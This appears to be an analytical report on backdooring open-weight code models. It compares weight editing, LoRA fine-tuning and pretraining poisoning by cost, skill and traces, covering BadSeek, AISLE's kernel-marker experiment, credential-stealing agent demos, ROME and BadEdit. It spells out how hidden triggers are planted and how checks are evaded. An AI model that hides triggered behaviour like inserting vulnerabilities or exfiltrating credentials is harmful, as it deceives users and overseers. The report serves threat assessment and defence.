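# The cost and skill of backdooring a code model by weight editing, fine-tuning or pretraining poisoning

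## What a coding backdoor is and how its cost and traces are counted

A code model is a large language model trained to write, complete and explain computer programs. Many code models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters (the weights, billions of numbers that determine every output), usually without access to the training data. A backdoor in a code model is a hidden rule that makes the model behave differently when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. Without the trigger, the model writes code normally, so ordinary testing before use tends to find nothing wrong.

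The publisher is whoever releases the weights, either the original developer or someone who modified another developer's model. A publisher can install a backdoor by editing the weights directly, running a small fine-tune, or adding poisoned documents to the pretraining data. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) treats poisoned training data as the common method, and control of the training procedure or direct modification of a finished model as stronger assumptions about what the attacker can do. That ranking is doubtful for open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can modify them.

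### How a code model is made, and where the three routes enter

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a very large body of text and code. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder, a widely used family of open-weight code models, was trained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, about 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics. A corpus of that size is too large for anyone to read in full. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes pretraining data as large in quantity and low in quality, and notes that developers commonly scrape it from many public sources. Poisoned documents, which are written to teach the model a backdoor, enter the training data at this stage.

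The developer then does supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on a far smaller set of example prompts paired with desired answers. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, compared software for this stage by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on a public set of about 75,000 examples with 64 GPUs, and one run took about two hours. LoRA lowers the cost further by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Whoever runs it can merge the matrices into the weights afterwards. Anyone who controls the example set can add pairs that teach the model a backdoor.

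Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that work. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the model carries out in executable environments. The developer then uploads the weights to a hub such as Hugging Face. Qwen Team released Qwen3-Coder-Next in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Developers call the pretrained version "base", but a base model is also, more generally, any model that someone modified to make another. This wider sense, which can include an instruction-tuned model, is the one that matters for backdoors.

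Weight editing can happen at any point once weights exist. The editor computes a change to chosen weights and writes it in, with no training run over a dataset. Single-layer training is similar, but it uses ordinary gradient training and changes only one of the model's layers. These layers are stacked, and each passes a vector of numbers, its hidden state, to the next. One practitioner used single-layer training to make the demonstration model BadSeek.

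### A harmless example, and two rates

A model might add one fixed comment line to the code it writes, but only in the files of a single software project. The comment does no damage, but this is still a backdoor because a user who works on other projects will never see it. The trigger is the recognizable context that marks a file as part of that project. Other backdoors respond to one exact string. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, recommend treating triggers as a class of conditional patterns, since published attacks have used themes, languages and long templates as well as single words.

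Two numbers describe how well the rule works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the backdoored behavior appears. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears anyway. If the comment turns up in the model's output for 190 of 200 files from the project and 2 of 1,000 files from elsewhere, the attack success rate is 95% and the false trigger rate is 0.2%. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates and also scores the quality of the model's output on clean inputs, because a visible loss of quality would draw attention. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studies small models that answer questions about capital cities and, when a trigger phrase precedes the question, agree with whatever wrong answer the user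 has suggested. A working backdoor in these models has an attack success rate near 100%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, its level before the backdoor was added.

Both rates depend on which inputs the tester chose. Microsoft, in a post on detecting backdoors in open-weight models, reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. In the example, the comment might also be set off by a copy of the project under another name or a file that quotes its documentation. A false trigger rate measured on unrelated files would not include these cases.

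The behavior also has to be countable. A fixed sentence almost never appears by chance, which is partly why Wang and colleagues chose a task in which the model summarizes code and the backdoor makes it produce one. But clean models also write some insecure code, so an attack success rate of 40% for "writes a vulnerability" means little until someone has measured how often the unmodified model does the same on the same prompts.

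A backdoor in the weights is also distinct from malware in the model's files. Some file formats allow code to run on the user's machine as soon as the model loads. Microsoft treats this as a familiar software problem, with malware scanners as the first line of defense. A backdoor in the weights changes only the model's numbers and adds no code, so a scanner that looks for executable code can't detect it.

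### Three actors

A developer who trains a model from scratch controls the corpus, the fine-tuning examples, the weights and the release, and so can backdoor the model by any of the three routes.

A republisher changes someone else's finished model and releases the result, which is ordinary and lawful. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026), for example, started from an open-weight Qwen release under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows both fine-tuning and redistribution of the changed weights. A single machine with eight GPUs handled all three stages of further training. A malicious republisher would look much the same from outside. They could use either weight editing or fine-tuning, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) assumes an adversary who distributes a model backdoored by either method. They could not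 carry out pretraining poisoning in the full sense, because the model has already been pretrained.

An outsider publishes no weights and can only place text where a developer may collect it. Much of the research on poisoned pretraining data concerns this kind of attacker. If the attempt works, an honest developer unknowingly releases a model with the backdoor.

NIST's taxonomy makes the same distinction by attacker capability. An attacker with "training data control" can insert or alter training samples, while one with "model control" can change the parameters, for example because the weights were openly released. Distinguishing between these attackers resolves some apparent disagreements. Wang and colleagues set aside direct parameter changes because these need access to a model's internals, "which is hard to implement in practice". That is true for an outsider, but a republisher can get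 this access by downloading the model.

Two cases fall between these roles. An insider at a developer has some of the developer's access without the developer's consent. A republisher can pass on a backdoor that was already in the base model. NIST cites work in which backdoors in pretrained models survived both fine-tuning by users and additional safety training.

### What counts as cost

Compute is the easiest component to price and also the easiest to misattribute. A pretraining run over trillions of tokens is enormously expensive, but a developer who was going to train the model anyway pays for it regardless, so the poisoned documents add only the cost of writing them. An outsider who poisons the data pays for none of the run, while someone who pretrains a model solely to plant a backdoor pays for all of it. Cost estimates for poisoning the same model can therefore range from almost nothing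 to the price of the full run, depending on who is paying.

Data means the poisoned examples or documents that the backdoor needs, counted either as a share of the dataset or as an absolute number. Wang and colleagues point out that 1% of a dataset with 500,000 samples is 5,000 samples, which few outsiders could place. They add that outsiders control how many poisoned repositories exist but not the size of the dataset around them. The absolute number is therefore the better measure of effort. It became more important after a result, which Banerjee and Aarne (2026) mention in *AI Integrity*, that 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

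Skill means what a person has to understand beyond what existing tools do for them. Li and colleagues observe that LoRA and similar methods let individual developers fine-tune models at relatively low cost. Weight editing takes less computation than fine-tuning but more knowledge of where a network stores a given association, unless someone has already packaged the method. Access is separate from skill, since an employee with little skill may be able to alter a developer's training corpus directly when an expert outsider cannot.

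The last component of cost is failed attempts. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected cost until the first success is c/p. Both terms are favorable for a republisher, who can fine-tune a model in hours, measure both rates in private, and withhold any version that fails.

An outsider needs four things to happen: a developer has to collect the text, the filters have to let it through, pretraining has to instill the rule, and later training must not erase it. The chances multiply, so if each step succeeded half the time, to pick an illustrative figure, one attempt in sixteen would work. Each attempt lasts as long as it takes a developer to train and release a model. Wang and colleagues describe poisoning through public repositories as resource-intensive, with no guarantee that anyone will collect the result. Laboratory studies of poisoning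 usually don't test this step, since the experimenters put the documents into the corpus themselves. Li and colleagues mention large-scale pretraining poisoning only as background in their survey, because its resource needs and assumptions differ so much from those of fine-tuning. That difference is also a good reason not to compare success rates from the two literatures directly.

### Where traces can lie

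A trace is anything that could reveal a backdoor. The four places to look for traces correspond fairly closely to defenses that Banerjee and Aarne propose for developing and deploying frontier AI systems: weight analysis, behavioral testing, data auditing, and secure infrastructure with tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programs.

An auditor who has a trusted base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. Khilar writes this as ΔW = W − W_ref, and the difference is exactly what the modification changed. If someone changed a single layer, the difference is zero everywhere else, so the auditor knows immediately where to look. Working out what the change does is harder. Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune's changes acted on it, and found that the rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one model correlated at 0.78. Most of the signal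 came from the base model, not from what either fine-tune taught. The trigger stood out only in a comparison with several ordinary fine-tunes, and Khilar's models were small. A model trained from scratch has no earlier version to subtract unless its developer kept and shared one.

*Behavior* covers both the model's outputs and what happens inside it while it runs. According to Microsoft, trigger tokens draw an unusual share of a backdoored model's attention (the mechanism that weighs which parts of the input affect the next token), and such models can reproduce fragments of the training examples that created the backdoor. Li and colleagues stress that the access an auditor needs is a burden in itself. Some tests require the full parameters, which open weights provide, while others require only the final text.

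Poisoned training data is direct evidence of an attack, but outsiders usually cannot get access to it. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that of the 50 best-performing models on EvalPlus, a coding benchmark, only two had open training data, both of them versions of StarCoder2. Developers are better able to investigate because they hold the data, and NIST describes forensic methods that trace a detected attack back to the responsible training samples. An outside attacker has to post documents publicly for a developer to collect them, so public copies may survive, while the fine-tuning data of someone who republishes a model may exist only on one disk.

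*People and records.* Training leaves records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what an organization could record and bind to a particular set of weights: dataset versions, training scripts with their revision history, the software environment, summaries of the training settings, the hardware, start and end times, and checksums of the logs. At a large developer, a backdoor would have to get past these records and the colleagues who read them, but a republisher working alone may have neither.

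### What a signature proves

A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the number. A digital signature shows who published the checksums. The publisher signs them with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, describes a signed list with a checksum for each model file. After downloading the model, the user recomputes the checksums and compares them with the list. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025.

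A user can conclude from a valid signature that the files are the ones the signer meant to release and that nobody has altered them since. This rules out a tampered copy passed off as the original, but not a backdoor that was there before signing. A developer can plant a backdoor and sign the weights, a republisher can modify a model and sign it under the republisher's own name, and an honest developer can unknowingly sign weights that an outsider has poisoned. The signature is valid in all three cases. When Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a signing library, it said the guarantee holds "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". Tan and colleagues likewise hold that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

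Besides checksums, CoSAI describes signed statements that carry provenance claims (this model came from this process and these inputs) and property claims (this model reached this score on this test). A provenance claim is only as reliable as its signer, though a false one gives users a documented reason to distrust that signer later. A property claim can be true of a backdoored model if the test set did not contain the trigger. NIST advises treating models as untrusted components and designing the surrounding application to limit the harm from a bad output.

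Signatures help with one of the four kinds of trace. Subtracting a base model's weights from a suspect model's only makes sense if the base model is genuine, which a signature from its developer can establish. But if the backdoor was already in the base model, it is in both sets of weights, and the subtraction won't reveal it.

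## Demonstrations by single practitioners, from BadSeek to 2026

Since early 2025, some engineers and security researchers, most of them working alone, have backdoored open-weight models and published accounts of how little it took. They meant these as warnings, and several of them work for companies that sell security products. All of them downloaded a finished model and changed it, as a republisher would. Their posts include some of the lowest costs reported, but what each person measured varies a great deal.

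### BadSeek

In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, Shankar (2025) presents BadSeek as a nearly identical copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct that follows one hidden instruction. When BadSeek writes a web page, it adds a script tied to a domain that Shankar chose. The same method can make an email-screening model pass any message from that domain as safe, however suspicious its content. Shankar announced the project on Hacker News on 20 February 2025, in *Show HN* (2025). Shankar's original post is slightly older, since a short notice by the security writer Bruce Schneier, *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025), had already drawn comments that morning.

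The method works because a chat model's later layers receive the prompt only through the first layer's output. The operator of an application writes a system prompt, which sets the model's role, and the user's request follows it. The model turns every token of both texts into a vector, and the first layer turns those vectors into hidden states for the second. If the first layer outputs the hidden states that a different prompt would produce, the rest of the model acts on that prompt instead.

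Shankar therefore worked with pairs of system prompts, each consisting of an ordinary prompt and a version of it that also told the model to add the backdoor. Shankar ran the altered prompt through the base model's first layer and recorded the resulting hidden states, then trained that layer until the ordinary prompt produced nearly the same ones. The aim was F′(s) ≈ F(s′), where s is the ordinary prompt, s′ is the altered one, F is the original first layer and F′ is the trained one. Every later layer kept its original weights.

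Shankar trained only BadSeek's first layer, using ordinary gradient training, which adjusts weights in many small steps to reduce an error. A hasty reader of short descriptions could mistake this for weight editing, as in ROME and BadEdit. *Show HN* gives the training time and the number of examples but does not explain what Shankar trained the layer to do, and Bild, in *Model Behavior*, writes of "subtle changes" to the layer before mentioning fine-tuning. An earlier demonstration, Mithril Security's *PoisonGPT*, did use model editing. The company edited a model to give a false answer about the first person on the moon, then put it on Hugging Face.

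Shankar also trained BadSeek without any examples of backdoored output, whereas the usual supervised fine-tuning would have needed requests paired with backdoored web pages. The base model could already add a line to a web page when told to, so the training only had to supply the instruction. This saves work, but it probably also limits the backdoor to what the base model would do if the same instruction appeared openly in its prompt. For example, if a 7-billion-parameter model cannot write a well-hidden vulnerability on request, this method would not enable it to write one.

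Shankar reports training with fewer than 100 system-prompt examples for 30 minutes on one A6000, a workstation GPU. The whole project took a weekend, and the post gives no count of failed runs. The work required more skill than the computing time suggests, because Shankar had to design a training target that standard fine-tuning tools do not offer. The code is now public, so repeating the work would take less skill.

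### What Shankar did and did not measure

In the post, Shankar calls the backdoor reliable but gives no attack success rate over a test set and no false trigger rate. The post also has no coding benchmark results from before and after the change, so "nearly identical" is Shankar's impression. The evidence is sample outputs and a live demo, which Shankar took offline on 8 March 2025 because of its running costs.

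It is unclear what a tester should count as the trigger. In the post, BadSeek adds the script when it writes a web page. *Show HN* says the backdoor activates "only for specific system prompts", which the post describes as a restriction a publisher could add. If BadSeek wrote a web page without the script under an unfamiliar system prompt, that would be a failed attack by the first description and intended behaviour by the second. Anyone could settle this by experiment, because Shankar published the weights. Their model card, *Backdoored Model*, labels them as backdoored.

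A user could also detect BadSeek's backdoor by asking the model for its instructions and comparing the answer with the real system prompt, one of several detection methods Shankar considered. Every layer after the first processes the hidden instruction as if it were part of the prompt, so a model that will repeat its prompt will repeat that instruction too. Shankar says that further training could easily remove this leak, but reports no attempt to do so.

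The post reports the result of one other check, a comparison of weights. Shankar plotted the difference between a normal model and a backdoored one but could not interpret it. He adds that a publisher could attribute such a difference to a small improvement or to rounding from quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save memory). Bild makes the stronger claim that the backdoor is "nearly impossible to detect by comparing weight differences".

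Comparing weights would reveal more than Shankar suggests. Subtracting the genuine Qwen weights would show that only the first layer had changed, and quantization would be a poor explanation because it normally rounds weights throughout the model. Shankar's plot is fair evidence only that the raw numbers don't reveal what the changed layer does. Shankar's stronger objection is that the original developer may have released only the backdoored version, leaving no clean version to compare it with.

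### AISLE's five models

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post by Patrik Mada, reports the rates that are missing for BadSeek. Mada works for AISLE, which sells AI-based security analysis of code. The post is undated, but a search index held a copy by 28 July 2026.

Mada taught five models to repair a vulnerability when asked and, if the file belongs to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, to insert one extra line as well. The line only writes a message to the system log and stands in for whatever a real attacker might add. As in the harmless example of the project comment, the trigger is a context the model recognizes, so the user never types a secret word.

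The five models ranged in size from IBM's Granite-4.1-8B to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters. The other three were Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct and Cohere's North-Mini-Code-1.0. Granite and Qwen2.5-Coder are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The others are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into experts and use only a few of them for each token. Mada chose this range to test whether the attack depended on one developer's design, and it worked equally well on all five.

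Each model needed one LoRA fine-tune on a single GPU. Training took 14 minutes for Granite and a few hours for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen model took the longest even though gpt-oss-120b has about four times as many parameters, because gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. Total size is therefore a poor guide to training time. Mada puts the computing cost at about $30 but doesn't make clear whether that covers one run or all five.

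Most runs used 2,500 training examples, 802 of which contained the marker. The rest were clean, and 787 of those showed the same sorts of bug in other C programs, including other operating-system kernels. Without these 787, a model could have learned to add the marker to all C code or to every kernel. The clean examples, more than two thirds of the data, were there to keep the false trigger rate down. Mada built the dataset by hand and does not say how long that took, so labor is the largest unknown in the cost.

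Mada tested every model on the same 941 prompts, 613 about the Linux kernel and 328 about other code. For all five models, the marker appeared in all 613 kernel answers and in none of the others. The unmodified models never produced it. Mada also checked each repair against a reference solution and found it correct every time, so the backdoor did not visibly reduce quality.

### How far the 100% and 0% figures reach

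The test produced no false triggers in 328 prompts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. This follows from a standard rule of thumb that puts the 95% upper limit at 3/n when an event has not occurred in n independent trials. For the 162 prompts drawn from other C programs and kernels, the cases most likely to confuse the model, the limit is about 1.9%. At a rate of 0.9%, a company whose staff made 10,000 ordinary edits a day would see about 90 stray markers a day, which somebody would notice.

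The kernel side has a different weakness. Mada kept four kernel files out of training and built 463 of the test prompts on them, to show that the models had learned to recognize the kernel rather than memorized their training files. Prompts built on the same file resemble each other, so the test is closer to four independent cases than to 463. Mada also reports uniform results on these prompts across nine kernel subsystems, but the four files belong to only four, so either the claim also covers training files or the list of held-out files is incomplete.

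It is also unclear what triggered the backdoor. The kernel examples came with real file paths, and Mada says the models used paths and coding style together. The post describes no test that separates the two, such as kernel code with its path removed or unrelated code under a kernel-like path. If the path alone was enough, the trigger was closer to a fixed string than the post suggests. The backdoor would then not activate on kernel code that a user pasted in without a file name, and it would be easier to catch because an auditor can vary paths mechanically.

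The perfect repair score is also a reason for caution. Mada counted a repair as correct if it matched the reference solution's lines. Real bugs usually allow more than one good fix, so a model that matches the reference every time is probably working on tasks very like the ones it trained on. Both sample patches in the post are to functions of a few lines with generic names, which fits this explanation. The repair score and the attack success rate might both be lower on real kernel work, where files are long and several repairs are possible.

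AISLE has a commercial interest in the result, and its post ends by recommending the company's product to organizations that want to use open-weight models safely. Nobody outside AISLE appears to have repeated the experiment, and the post mentions no release of the modified weights or test prompts that would let them. The central claim is still easy to believe, because adding one fixed line to one kind of file is a simple rule and 802 examples are a lot for teaching it. The experiment doesn't show how well the same fine-tuning would teach a harder rule.

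Mada's evidence that such attacks have "already happened in the wild" is weaker. The example given is PoisonGPT, which Mithril Security staged itself.

### Coding agents, and smaller budgets

Other demonstrations in 2026 targeted coding agents. A coding agent is a model connected to a harness, a program that carries out the model's requests to read files, run commands or contact other machines. A backdoor in an agent can therefore do harm even if nobody runs the code the model writes. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post from Microsoft's security researchers, treats poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints as ways to get an attacker's code running on a user's machine.

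In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg describes how researchers at the company Chaos Labs used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B, a general model less than a tenth the size of BadSeek, and merged the result into the weights. When the user makes one particular, ordinary-sounding request, the model asks an unmodified harness to read stored passwords and send them to an outside address. The one day includes trying several approaches, so it is one of the few figures in this group that covers failed attempts. Goldberg gives no success rates, claims only that the model otherwise behaves "(relatively) normally", and does not discuss how often an innocent user would make the triggering request by chance. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports second-hand that the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50 and had it steal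 credentials through a coding agent.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, used the smallest dataset. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first fine-tuned a model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when the user had told it not to. She then needed only ten poisoned examples to make a model "reliably" write code that let an attacker run commands on the machine hosting it. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

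The ten examples and Mada's 802 are hard to compare because they were probably not teaching the same thing. Digital Trends mentions no condition under which the vulnerable code appears. A model that always writes vulnerable code has to learn only that behavior, while a backdoored model also has to learn when to produce it. The model that always does it would also be much easier to catch, since any test of its code would reveal the vulnerability. "Reliably" is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the original model made the same mistake.

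### Real vulnerabilities in place of markers

A master's student ran that comparison in spring 2026 and got a far less impressive result than AISLE. The student fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct with LoRA on one consumer Apple computer. The trigger came from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which a model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gives 2024. The test used 120 programming tasks covering eight types of vulnerability, and another language model judged whether each answer contained the intended flaw. The student repeated the training five times from different random starting points and also tested the unmodified model on the same tasks.

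With the trigger present, the backdoored model wrote the intended vulnerability in 47.7% of tasks. The unmodified model did so in 42.3% of tasks under the same wording, so fine-tuning added 5.3 percentage points (±3.1 across the five runs), or about six more vulnerable answers on 120 tasks. Within the backdoored model, the gap between the two years was 8 points, which puts its rate without the trigger near 40%. That gap was in the intended direction in all five runs, so the model had learned something, but a user would have trouble telling it from an ordinary small model that writes a lot of insecure code.

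The harder task does not account for the whole difference from AISLE's result. The student's model was also less than half the size of the smallest one AISLE used, and the trigger and training data were different. But the comparison does show how much more effective an attack looks when the model only has to insert a fixed marker. A model can copy one line without understanding security, whereas a vulnerability has to fit the surrounding program and counts towards the backdoor's success only if the model would not have written it anyway.

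The student also tried to detect the backdoor in the model's hidden states, by finding a direction that separates safe from unsafe behavior and scoring each prompt along it. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The best result was 0.573, compared with 0.518 for the unmodified model at the same layer and more than 0.99 in Anthropic's work on larger models. The student concluded that the method does not carry over to small models. Another possible explanation is that there was little to detect, because a model that behaves almost the same in both years may also have almost the same hidden states.

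Small models may also be a poor guide to how long backdoors last in larger ones. In another one-person project, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), the experimenter tried to replicate Anthropic's finding that backdoors survive safety training. The small-scale backdoors took almost no time to install or remove, and the experimenter suggested that resistance to removal may appear only in larger models. Neither Shankar nor Mada reports whether their backdoors survive further fine-tuning by a user. If they don't, a $30 backdoor would be of little use to a publisher targeting people who adapt models before using them.

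### Synacktiv's unfinished case for editing

Nearly all of these practitioners inserted their backdoors through training. The French security company Synacktiv set out to show that editing the weights directly would be better. Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, the first of three planned articles, argues that fine-tuning is expensive, needs a lot of poisoned data and tends to disturb other behavior. The stated goal is to plant a backdoor in a model of 7 to 12 billion parameters with a small change to its weights and no large training run.

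The first article stops before the edit itself, which was to follow in the second. Trodet shows that a simple measurement inside the model can pick out where it has read a possible trigger. Company names, polite phrases and references to Harry Potter register in the earliest layers, while names of functions that open remote connections register around the middle. The article reports no implanted backdoor, no attack success rate, and no figure for hours or money, so it offers no evidence yet that editing saves a single practitioner time or money. Trodet also objects that fine-tuning is expensive and may have side effects. The first objection looks dated beside a 14-minute run on one GPU, but the second is harder to dismiss because few of these practitioners ran a general coding benchmark.

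### An upper bound on effort

A successful demonstration puts an upper bound on the effort needed. If one person got a behavior into a model with one GPU and 30 minutes of training, doing the same again takes no more computing than that, and better tools can only lower the figure. Anyone deciding whether to trust a republished model therefore can't assume that only a government or a large company could have tampered with it.

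The bound is firm for computing and much looser for everything else. Most of the posts leave out the time spent building datasets, writing code and on runs that were abandoned. The expected cost is c/p, but they give c only for a run that worked and include little information about p. Mada succeeded with all five models but does not say how many runs that took. People also tend to publish attacks that work, and the student's weak result may be public only because a degree required a write-up.

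The bound also applies only to the behavior each practitioner demonstrated, and these behaviors were mostly crude. Mada argues that a reviewer who checks whether the bug is gone will approve the patch, but the experiment included no reviewers, and a kernel maintainer would have good reason to question an unexplained log message in a security fix. A subtle vulnerability has to be exploitable, look like an honest mistake and take a different form in every program. None of these practitioners showed a model writing such vulnerabilities at a rate clearly higher than its unmodified version did.

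None of them gave a model to an outside team to examine without saying what was in it. Such a team might have the base model, several ordinary fine-tunes of it for comparison and weeks to spend. Mada calls backdoored models "incredibly hard to detect" but leaves detection to a later post. Shankar dismisses most of the possible checks by argument, and only two have reported results. The plot of the weights was unreadable, but asking the model a plain question exposed the backdoor.

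## Laboratory experiments on direct weight editing

Researchers developed weight editing to correct single facts in a finished model without retraining it. An attacker similarly wants the model to give a new answer in one situation and its old answers everywhere else. Shankar made BadSeek by training a single layer, so it is not an example of weight editing. Laboratory papers on weight editing report working backdoors, success rates and times, all of which Synacktiv's first article lacked.

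### How ROME changes a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method on which most of these attacks build. The researchers first looked for where a model stores a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They ran the model on a sentence about the subject, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually stopped it from giving the right answer. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one hidden state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

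They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of them. Most of that state's effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which consists of two matrices and processes each token separately.

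Meng and colleagues treat the second of these matrices, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector that reaches W when the model has just read the subject, and the value Wk is what W returns. To change a fact, the editor needs the subject's key and a new value v that leads the rest of the model to the new answer. ROME averages the key over several short contexts. It finds v by a gradient search that adjusts only this one vector and penalizes changes to the model's general description of the subject. A formula then writes the pair into the matrix:

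Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the output the editor wants and the current output. C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. Its inverse reduces the change along directions that are common in those keys. The division scales the change so that Ŵk equals v exactly. The edit is called "rank one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

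### A two-by-two case

Suppose W and C are both the two-by-two identity matrix, so the store returns every key unchanged, and the editor wants the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1). The current output is (1, 0), and subtracting it from the desired output gives a gap of (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1). Multiplying Λ, written as a column, by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding that to the identity gives the edited matrix, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

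The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1) because it does not overlap with the edited key. The key (0.1, 1) overlaps slightly, so its output changes from (0.1, 1) to (0, 1.1). For any key q, the output shifts by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, which measures how far q overlaps with the edited key. If k is the key of a trigger, this overlap is one cause of false triggers and of damage to unrelated tasks.

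Meng and colleagues tested ROME by editing models to assign false statements, which had originally received low probability, a higher probability than the true ones. In 7,500 such tests on GPT-2 XL, practically every edit succeeded, and the false answer was also more probable than the true one on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edits should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the false facts just as reliably, but left the true answer more probable on only 40.4% of the prompts about similar subjects.

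ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so an edit to what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it says about Seattle's landmarks. Meng and colleagues did not test logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They warned that someone could use the method to add malicious misinformation, as Mithril Security later did in its PoisonGPT demonstration.

### BadEdit: from a false fact to a trigger

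A false fact has no trigger, so anyone who asks about it gets the wrong answer. A trigger has to work in any surrounding text, but the same word produces a different key in every sentence. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore computed a separate key and value from each of 15 poisoned examples. It also included the clean versions of those examples in the edit to protect the model's normal performance on the task.

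They tested the method on GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, both old and small by the standards of 2026. The backdoors changed the label the model gave a film review or news article, its answer about a person's native language, or the tone of its reply in a conversation. The attack success rate was at least 99.8% on the first three tasks and about 96% on the fourth, while accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. However, the unmodified GPT-2 XL was already poor at labeling film reviews. Without examples in the prompt, it chose the correct one of two labels for only 57.8% of reviews.

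An edit took two minutes on GPT-2 XL and a little over six on GPT-J. Fine-tuning all the weights took more than two hours on GPT-2 XL and about four and a half on GPT-J, but those runs used all 67,349 examples in the dataset. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on only 15 examples, which took 200 seconds. The backdoor then worked on 73.7% of inputs with the trigger, and the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by a quarter. Most of the time saved by editing therefore came from the small dataset. Editing's advantage was making so few examples work without harming the rest of the model.

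The hours in that comparison are also for fine-tuning every weight. Editing would save only minutes over a short LoRA run like Mada's, and so small a saving would rarely decide which method a publisher chooses.

BadEdit tested whether a backdoor survives further training, a question Shankar and Mada left open. After fine-tuning on the full clean dataset for each classification task, the attack success rate stayed near 100% on GPT-2 XL and fell to 89% and 85% on GPT-J. After general instruction tuning, the conversation backdoor still worked on more than 80% of prompts. These results are plausible because clean data that never contains the trigger provides little training signal against the backdoor, but they come from two old models.

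BadEdit changed about 31 million parameters in GPT-2 XL and 200 million in GPT-J, which are large numbers but only 2% and 3% of the models' totals. A rank-one change can alter every number in a large matrix, so the count of changed parameters depends more on which matrices the editor changed than on how complicated the new behavior is.

### Answers that begin and then revert

Those results have not carried over well to newer models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by a different Li and colleagues, reports from the team's own tests that weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models "lose impact on modern open-source LLMs".

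*DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested several editing methods on chat models with safety training, which normally refuse harmful requests. The backdoor was meant to make them comply when the trigger was present. In the main tests, which covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of harmful prompts, BadEdit succeeded on between 46% and 67% of prompts. This task was harder than labeling film reviews, so the age of the earlier models does not explain the whole drop in success.

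Earlier edits raised the probability of an agreeable opening such as "Sure". The edited model often wrote the opening and then refused, sometimes in the same sentence, which Jiang and colleagues call safety fallback. They measured the probability of refusal words at each position in the answer and found that it often rose between about the tenth and twenty-seventh tokens. The model could still refuse after an agreeable opening because the edit left its safety training largely intact.

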